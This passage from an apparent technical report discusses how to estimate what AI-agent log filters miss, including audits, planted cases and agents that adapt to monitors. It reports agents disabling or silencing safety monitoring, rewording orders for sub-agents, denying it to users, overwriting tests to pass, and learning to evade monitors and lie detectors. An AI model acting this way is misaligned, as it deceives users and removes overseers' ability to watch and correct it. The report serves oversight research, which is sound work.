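### Sampling more heavily at higher scores

If the filter gives scores, most of its misses are probably just below the threshold. The team can audit those segments more often and correct for the imbalance with inverse-probability weights. Each miss that the auditors find counts as 1/π misses, where π is the probability that its segment was in the sample:

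estimated misses = sum of 1/π over all misses found

If the team audits one in ten segments from a group, each miss it finds there counts as ten. The Begg–Greenes correction applies the same weighting to two groups, flagged and cleared segments.

Suppose eight of the ten misses are among the 90,000 cleared segments with the highest scores, and two are among the other 810,000. The team can audit 10,000 segments. The table compares three ways to divide the audits. The standard deviation measures how far the estimate typically is from the true value of ten.

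| Audits of high scores | Audits of the rest | Misses found on average | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.11 | 30 |
| 4,000 | 6,000 | 0.37 | 21 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 41 |

The first row is the same as random sampling. Putting nearly all audits near the threshold finds seven times as many misses, but it gives the worst estimate, because a single miss found in the rest would count as 810 misses. The middle row gives the best estimate and still finds three times as many misses as random sampling, but its standard deviation of 21 is very large for a true value of ten.

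A team doesn't know in advance where its filter's misses are. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) describes a method that chooses examples in batches and uses the labels from earlier batches to decide where to look next. Whatever the method, the team has to record each segment's sampling probability and keep it above zero, because weighting can't correct for misses among low-scoring segments if the team never audits them.

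### Planting known cases

A team can estimate the filter's recall by planting bad segments in the logs and counting how many the filter flags. If it flags k of m planted cases, its estimated recall is k/m. If it flags 90 of 100, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 82% to 95%. If it flags all of 60, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/60, or 5%, on its miss rate for such cases. This method takes far fewer reviews than a random audit because the team already knows where the problems are.

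But the result applies only to problems like the planted ones. Let u be the share of real problems that are of other kinds. Then

recall = (1 − u) × recall on planted kinds + u × recall on other kinds

If a filter catches 95% of the kinds of problem a team has planted but only 10% of other kinds, and those other kinds make up a fifth of real problems, its overall recall is 78%. The team can't measure the figures for the other kinds by planting cases, since nobody can plant a kind of problem that nobody has thought of. Anthropic's auto mode missed real overeager actions about three times as often as synthetic examples of data leaks, so a test using only the synthetic leaks would have made it look much better than it was.

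Planted cases can also be unrealistically easy to recognise, for example if one language model wrote them all in the same style. Copying a real harmless log and changing only the steps needed to make it bad can reduce this problem. Passing these copies through the whole cascade also tests the reviewer, as long as the reviewer can't tell them from real logs.

### Comparing two filters

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and then catching a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch estimates the share of all fish that they marked. This is called capture and recapture. If a first filter catches n₁ problems, a second catches n₂, and both catch the same m, then

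estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose a second filter catches 60 of the 100 problems in the running example, including 54 of the 90 that the first one caught. The estimated total is 90 × 60/54 = 100, which is correct. The second filter's catches also serve as a test set for the first filter, which caught 54 of those 60, so its estimated recall is 90%.

The method assumes that catching a problem with one filter makes it no more or less likely that the other will catch it too. The table keeps both filters' totals the same and changes only the overlap:

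| Problems the second filter catches | Caught by both | Estimated total | Estimated recall of the first filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 54 of the first filter's catches and 6 of its misses | 54 | 100 | 90% |
| 60 of the first filter's catches and none of its misses | 60 | 90 | 100% |
| 50 of the first filter's catches and all 10 of its misses | 50 | 108 | 83% |

When both filters miss the same logs, as in the second row, the first filter looks perfect. This is likely with two similar models. The best judges in the TRACE tests would also make a poor pair, because they seem to make largely the same mistakes. A text rule and a comparison of files before and after the run would make a better pair, but both would still miss some of the same harm, such as harm on a machine that neither covers.

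With more than two filters, a team can use an estimator developed by the statistician Anne Chao. It estimates the total number of problems by adding f₁²/(2f₂) to the number found, where f₁ is the number that exactly one filter caught and f₂ the number that exactly two caught. If f₁ is 6 and f₂ is 9, the formula gives two missed problems. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies the idea to legal and scientific document searches and reports good results in simulations. When some problems are harder for every filter to catch, the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

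Cases where filters disagree can be worth reading even if the estimate is unreliable. Dubois and colleagues recommend running keyword rules, other programmed checks and LLM scanners in parallel and reviewing the cases where their results differ.

### How evaluators validate their tools

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) thoroughly checks the cases of cheating it detects but can't say how many it misses. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the method. Three language models read each transcript using a rubric that lists known kinds of cheating and has an "other" category for the rest. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average of at least 5. People then checked every reported case of successful cheating, which reduces false positives, but CAISI warns that there could still be false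 negatives. Hamin and Edelman's overview of the results gives rates of successful cheating between 0.1% and 4.8% of logs, depending on the benchmark and the kind of cheating, and labels them all as lower bounds.

To avoid missing whole kinds of cheating, the center started with "overzealous" reviewers. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives the example of flagging every internet search and removing the false positives later. The center also stored people's labels to test later versions against them, and used disagreements between the three models to find unclear rules in the rubric.

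Dubois and colleagues, in a guide to which CAISI contributed, deal with misses more directly. If a scanner records only positive cases, they advise also sampling the cases it didn't record. They recommend drawing the test set from every category and from borderline scores, with synthetic examples for rare categories. Ideally, the people who label the test set don't know what the scanner decided.

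Dubois and colleagues give the example of a scanner for refusals in cybersecurity tests. They chose to label a quarter of the dataset by hand and report an F1 score of 0.998 on 400 samples. This works well for refusals, which were common enough to affect the test results. If only one transcript in 10,000 were bad, a random set of 400 would most likely contain no bad ones, and the scanner's recall would remain unknown. Dubois and colleagues list the right size for a test set as an open question.

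### Turning an audit finding into a rule

Suppose an auditor finds the invoice run. The team could then add a rule that escalates any run that changes only test files when the user asked for a bug fix. Before turning the rule on, the team can run it over old logs to see how many segments it would escalate each day, and review a sample of the matches to estimate its precision.

None of this measures the rule's recall. The rule is certain to flag the invoice run because the team wrote it to do so. The other matches in the old logs don't help either, because the rule selected them, which is verification bias again. StepShield's results with regular expressions suggest that the team needs cases it didn't use to write the rule, such as those found in later audits or planted by someone who hasn't read the rule.

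Even careful evaluators can run into this problem. While validating their refusal scanner, Dubois and colleagues noticed that some agents gave up and claimed the task was impossible. They added this behaviour to the scanner's definition of an indirect refusal, then checked the scanner against the same validation set again. The change was sensible, but the new definition was likely to do better on the transcripts that had inspired it, so only new transcripts could show how well it worked in general. They warn in their guide against fitting a scanner too closely to specific cases.

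The same bias affects a team that keeps adding rules until its audit sample contains no more misses and then reports recall from that sample. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) gives a simple example. Lawyers want to find half of the relevant documents in a large collection. They take a random sample that contains ten relevant documents, and stop searching once they have found five of those ten. On average, they will have found only about 45% of all relevant documents, because they use the sample to decide when to stop and tend to stop when it happens to overstate their progress. Lewis and colleagues correct for this with a stricter stopping rule. The simplest solution for a log team is to draw a new audit sample after the last change to the filter. The team can keep the old cases to check that later changes don't break existing rules.

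## Agents that adapt to the filter

A recall estimate from audits or planted cases holds only while agents behave much as they did when they produced those logs. Adaptive agents change their behaviour in response to the filter, so a filter that caught 90% of problems last month may catch far fewer this month, even if its rules haven't changed.

### Four cases

Only the last of these cases requires an agent that sets out to deceive anyone:

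| Case | Why the filter misses a problem | Does recall on ordinary logs still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager agent | No rule covers what the agent did | Yes, if the logs are recent |
| Agent trained on flags | Training strengthened the behaviour that the filter missed | No, recall falls as training goes on |
| Agent that learns of the filter during a run | The agent works around the filter or switches it off | Only to runs without that information |
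| Concealing agent | The agent picks actions that it expects the filter to clear | No |

Transluce's study of real coding sessions mostly describes overeager agents, which don't hide what they do, although it calls the behaviour "monitor evasion". The term covers any agent that weakens or skips a check on its own work without the user's permission, even if it tells the user. Zhang reports severe cases in 1.9% of 4,990 public sessions and 0.0% of 3,671 of Transluce's own (at most one session, given rounding). In one public session, the user had started a formal delivery workflow. The agent reasoned that it should follow the workflow, then decided that the fix was too small to need it and wrote the code directly.

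The study didn't test whether any agent changed its behaviour in response to a log filter, so these rates don't measure how often agents evade one. They are also hard to generalise. As Zhang points out, one user's sessions supplied almost half of the severe cases, possibly because that user had written explicit review rules. Many other sessions contained no review that an agent could have weakened, so the rate among sessions with checks must be higher than 1.9%. An LLM judge could identify these cases from the transcripts, which is the useful finding for staged review. A team that finds such cases in an audit can add a rule for skipped checks and expect it to keep working.

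An agent can learn about a filter during a run from its instructions, the project's files or a refusal. OpenAI reported two incidents of this kind in October 2026. In *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, Zorz (2026) writes that both agents were doing routine engineering work when they considered whether to leave the safety monitor on.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) dates the first incident to 3 October. A researcher asked an agent to build test tasks from employees' feedback on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and told it not to post anything there. When the monitor stalled, the agent first concluded that the ban on posting didn't cover safety alerts, and its sub-agent warned against silencing them. The agent then changed its mind and had the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody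 received them. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

OpenAI discovered the second incident on 6 October. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra was changing a program to match a reference version. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor, but it gave its own sub-agent a looser instruction, which both then treated as permission to remove the monitor. When the user asked directly, the agent denied removing it.

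Both agents interfered with the monitoring itself rather than disguising an action to get it past a filter. Even a filter with perfect recall is useless if nobody receives its alerts. According to Zorz, OpenAI gave neither incident its highest severity rating, and no automatic system stopped either run. OpenAI had also seen several monitored agents launch new workloads with monitoring turned off. It has instructed Auto-review to block attempts to disable monitoring, and plans to automatically shut down any workload with inadequate monitoring. A log team could also compare its list of started runs with the logs it received, and escalate any run without a log.

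OpenAI suggests the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but says it has no satisfying explanation yet. It plans to compare matched test cases, rerun the agents from the same point and examine their activations. This should help distinguish a model that doesn't understand why monitoring matters from one with a tendency to evade it. The false denial in the second incident looks more like concealment than anything in the first, where the agent's report was true but left out what mattered.

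Deliberate concealment is the hardest case to study because when it succeeds, the log looks harmless. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports one example, a July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face by hundreds of OpenAI agents, and says a later report found the agents had cooperated in concealment.

### What training on flags teaches

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. If a flag lowers the score, training favours honest work, but it also favours any cheating that the filter misses, even if the model has no information about the filter.

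Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in 2025 by penalising a model whenever a monitor found a plan for reward hacking in its reasoning text. According to Cundy and Gleave's summary in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), the reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. This is a problem for any filter that depends on what agents write about their actions, as Belenky and colleagues' encoder did.

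*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested monitors that read only the answer. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems that it could also "pass" by overwriting the tests. Without a monitor, all ten training runs ended in reward hacking. When the researchers deducted points whenever a probe or an LLM judge flagged an answer, most runs still ended that way.

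The judge's accuracy on the first three of these runs fell by 43% during training. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. These estimates are rough (one interval spans 14% to 51%), but they suggest that a different LLM wouldn't have caught most of what the first one missed.

For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by reversing some of the correct labels at random. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as the real ones, even where the real ones had been more accurate before training. Random errors have no pattern that an agent can learn to exploit, whereas a real filter tends to miss the same kind of segment every time. The real monitors all scored about the same on a fixed test set before training, but the more capable ones held up better during it, so a test on old logs would not have distinguished them.

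Light penalties failed to stop the hacking, while heavy penalties suppressed it more often but made evasion more likely. Under the heaviest penalties, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers. The experiments cover one small model that wrote no reasoning, and the main results come from one known loophole, so the percentages won't transfer to large agents.

Training doesn't always end in evasion. Cundy and Gleave trained models to answer questions about information in their instructions, with a probe as a lie detector. An undetected lie earned 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. One training method, GRPO, lets the model try out its own answers. The other, DPO, uses a fixed set of answer pairs. The table shows three of the trained models:

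| Training method | Detector's recall | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the model lied in most answers whenever the detector's recall was below about 70%. A larger penalty for drifting from the starting model reduced lying at around that level of recall, and a large enough penalty almost eliminated it. DPO gave the model much less opportunity to discover which lies went undetected. The results come from a single dataset with simulated human ratings, and Cundy and Gleave are unsure whether they would hold for much larger models.

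### The argument that measured recall is too high

The general argument against relying on a filter's measured recall has three premises:

1. Nobody reviews the segments that the filter clears.
2. An agent, or the process that trains it, can learn what the filter clears.
3. The agent can achieve the same effect through actions that the filter doesn't flag.

If all three hold, the filter will increasingly clear the segments that contain an adaptive agent's problems, and recall measured on ordinary logs will overstate recall against that agent. Cunningham and colleagues raised the same concern when they warned about prompts that a filter reliably clears.

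Random audits contradict the first premise. They select segments by chance, so an agent has no pattern to learn. They can expose a new habit from training that affects many runs, but would probably miss a rare act. An LLM auditor that reads the same text as the filter may share its weaknesses, as the three extra judges did, so it also needs evidence from outside the agent's account.

The second premise fails if the agent gets no information about the filter. That seems achievable for review after the fact, because the team can keep the filter's rules out of the agent's reach and the flags out of training. But when a check runs before execution, every refusal reveals something about the rule behind it.

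Keeping flags out of training is difficult because dropping flagged runs from the training data also trains on the flags. Suppose an agent cheats in two ways, equally often, and the filter flags 90% of one kind and 10% of the other, so its recall is 50%. If a company removes all flagged runs and trains the next version on the rest, five runs of the first kind and 45 of the second remain from every 100 cheating runs. If the new version cheats in those proportions, the filter's recall drops to 18%, and after another round it drops to 11%. Cheating may become rarer overall because half of the examples are gone, but most of what remains is the kind the filter usually misses.

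Wong and colleagues tried dropping flagged runs instead of penalising them. This stopped one form of adaptation to probes, in which the model's activations shift until the same text gets a lower score, but the model still learned the hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Dropping runs brought no benefit with LLM judges. A company that wants to train against cheating and also measure it therefore needs a separate detector that never influences training, as Cundy and Gleave recommend. The two detectors should use different evidence, since a second LLM judge would probably lose accuracy along with the first.

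Changing the rules can also help, because an agent that has adapted to the old filter hasn't necessarily adapted to the new one. Simply lowering the threshold may be enough. In the model that lied in 93% of its answers, most lies scored just low enough to pass, but many still scored well above honest answers. Cundy and Gleave note that a lower threshold would have caught them but produced more false positives. This is another reason for log teams to audit more heavily just below the threshold, where a growing cluster of segments could be an early sign of adaptation. But rule changes stop helping if the new flags are also used in training, and every change makes earlier recall estimates out of date.

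The third premise is strongest for filters that match text. Effect rules are much harder to avoid, because they work whichever command the agent used. An agent would then have to get a different test result without changing the tests, which may not be possible.

Effect rules cover only what the team recorded, and they depend on a record that the agent can't change. In OpenAI's second incident, the agent replaced a test requiring the monitor to be present with one requiring it to be absent, so a check that ran only the project's own tests would have passed.

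A filter that agents can evade may still reduce misbehaviour if evading it takes a lot of effort. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) models a similar problem, in which people decide how much to use a language model when a detector may penalise them. It proves that the detector never increases use if gaming it is effectively impossible, or if gaming brings less benefit the further someone is over the detector's threshold. An agent that needs fifty extra steps to reach its goal unflagged is in a similar position, and the extra steps give the filter more chances to flag something.

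So the conclusion is sound for an agent that has had a chance to learn about a text filter, but it doesn't establish the size of the drop. It also doesn't apply to an overeager agent that has never received any signal from the filter. A team can't tell which situation it is in from a falling number of flags alone. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. However, The Stack quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra's reasoning text contains less incriminating information and often leaves out evidence that the monitor needs. If a monitor's recall fell from 80% to 40%, it would raise half as many correct flags even if the agent's behaviour didn't change. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better aligned, so some of the improvement is probably real.

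### The inspection game

Game theorists use the inspection game to study how much checking it takes to deter someone from breaking a rule. Let g be what an agent gains, compared with honest work, from a deviation that nobody detects. Let L be what it loses, again compared with honest work, if someone does. If the probability of detection is p, the expected gain from deviating is

(1 − p)g − pL

This is negative, so deviation stops paying, when

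p > g / (g + L)

If the loss equals the gain, p has to exceed 50%. The formula can also be turned around to give the loss needed for deterrence at a given detection probability, which is g(1 − p)/p:

| Detection probability | Loss needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---:|
| 81% (filter and reviewer in the running example) | 0.23 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 18% (filter after one round of training on unflagged runs) | 4.6 |
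| 0.11% (random audit alone) | 899 |

If the only consequence of detection is that the team discards the result, the agent may lose nothing compared with not having finished the task. In that case L is zero, and deviating is worthwhile unless detection is certain. Auto mode's refusals are similar, since a blocked agent usually tries another approach.

False alarms weaken deterrence because they punish honest work as well. If a share f of honest runs also suffers the loss L, the condition becomes

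p > (g + fL) / (g + L)

With equal gain and loss and a 20% false-alarm rate, p has to exceed 60% instead of 50%.

The team also has an incentive to stop reviewing when problems become rare. If a review costs $0.01 and finding a problem averts $50 of harm, a team that only compares costs will stop once fewer than one segment in 5,000 is bad. But once it stops, the agent can again gain by deviating. In equilibrium, the agent deviates just often enough to make review worth its cost, and a harsher penalty leads to less review without reducing the number of deviations. A team can avoid this by fixing its audit rate in advance and keeping to it even after months of clean results.

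### Whether agents respond to such incentives

Reinforcement learning trains models to respond to incentives, so the formula should work best there. In the experiment by Wong and colleagues, an undetected hack earned 3.5 points. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time when hacking started to spread, and so earned about 1.55 points on average. With a 90%-accurate simulated monitor, which also penalised one honest attempt in ten, the researchers put the expected reward at 0.8 for hacking and about 1.25 for honest attempts. The same calculation for a 70%-accurate monitor gives 1.4 for hacking and 0.65 for honest attempts. The two expected rewards are equal when the monitor is about 82% accurate. Wong and colleagues report that the models' performance after training against the simulated monitors fits the expected value of hacking.

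They also found that using easier problems reduced hacking without any detection. When the untrained model already solved 49% of the problems instead of 20%, 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking, compared with all of them on the hard problems. In terms of the game, honest work earned more reward, which made g smaller and L larger.

The lie-detector experiment doesn't fit the simple formula as well. An undetected lie gained one point over the truth and a detected lie lost two, so lying should have stopped being worthwhile once the detector caught more than a third of lies. Instead, lying dominated until recall reached about 70%. This is probably because p is the probability of detecting the lies the model tells, while the detector's recall is an average over the lies in a test set. A detector with 60% recall misses 40% of those lies, and a model that learns to tell only the kind it misses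 would almost never be caught. Cundy and Gleave found that the trained models almost always evaded the detector they had trained against. They think that at around 90% recall, undetected lies were too rare in the training data for the system that assigned the rewards to pick them up.

There is much less reason to expect the risk of being caught to deter an agent that has finished training. A warning in its instructions gives it no experience of being caught, and experiments on how language models respond to penalties give little support for deterrence. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) repeated a study in which players decide how many tokens to contribute to a group. When players could punish one another, people contributed about 12 more tokens in the final round, while language models contributed 0.25 to 2.32 fewer, depending on the model's size.

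*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that models playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other, made much the same choices at ordinary and high stakes. Multiplying g and L by the same number leaves g/(g + L) unchanged, so a perfectly calculating player would often do the same, and the result doesn't show that the models ignore incentives. A more telling result is that switching the game from English to Vietnamese often reversed a model's behaviour, although the payoffs were the same. Both studies used simple games and older or smaller models, and neither tested an agent with a job to finish.

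The published accounts of OpenAI's two incidents describe agents weighing what their instructions allowed, but don't mention them estimating the chance of being caught. If that is typical, a higher chance of detection would help people find such cases but wouldn't prevent many of them. Clearer instructions might prevent more, provided that agents pass them on intact. The Astra agent was explicitly ordered never to disable the monitor, but the order was no longer effective once the agent reworded it for a sub-agent. Sending the original wording to every sub-agent would take only a few tokens and would give reviewers a fixed text to compare with the sub-agent's actions.
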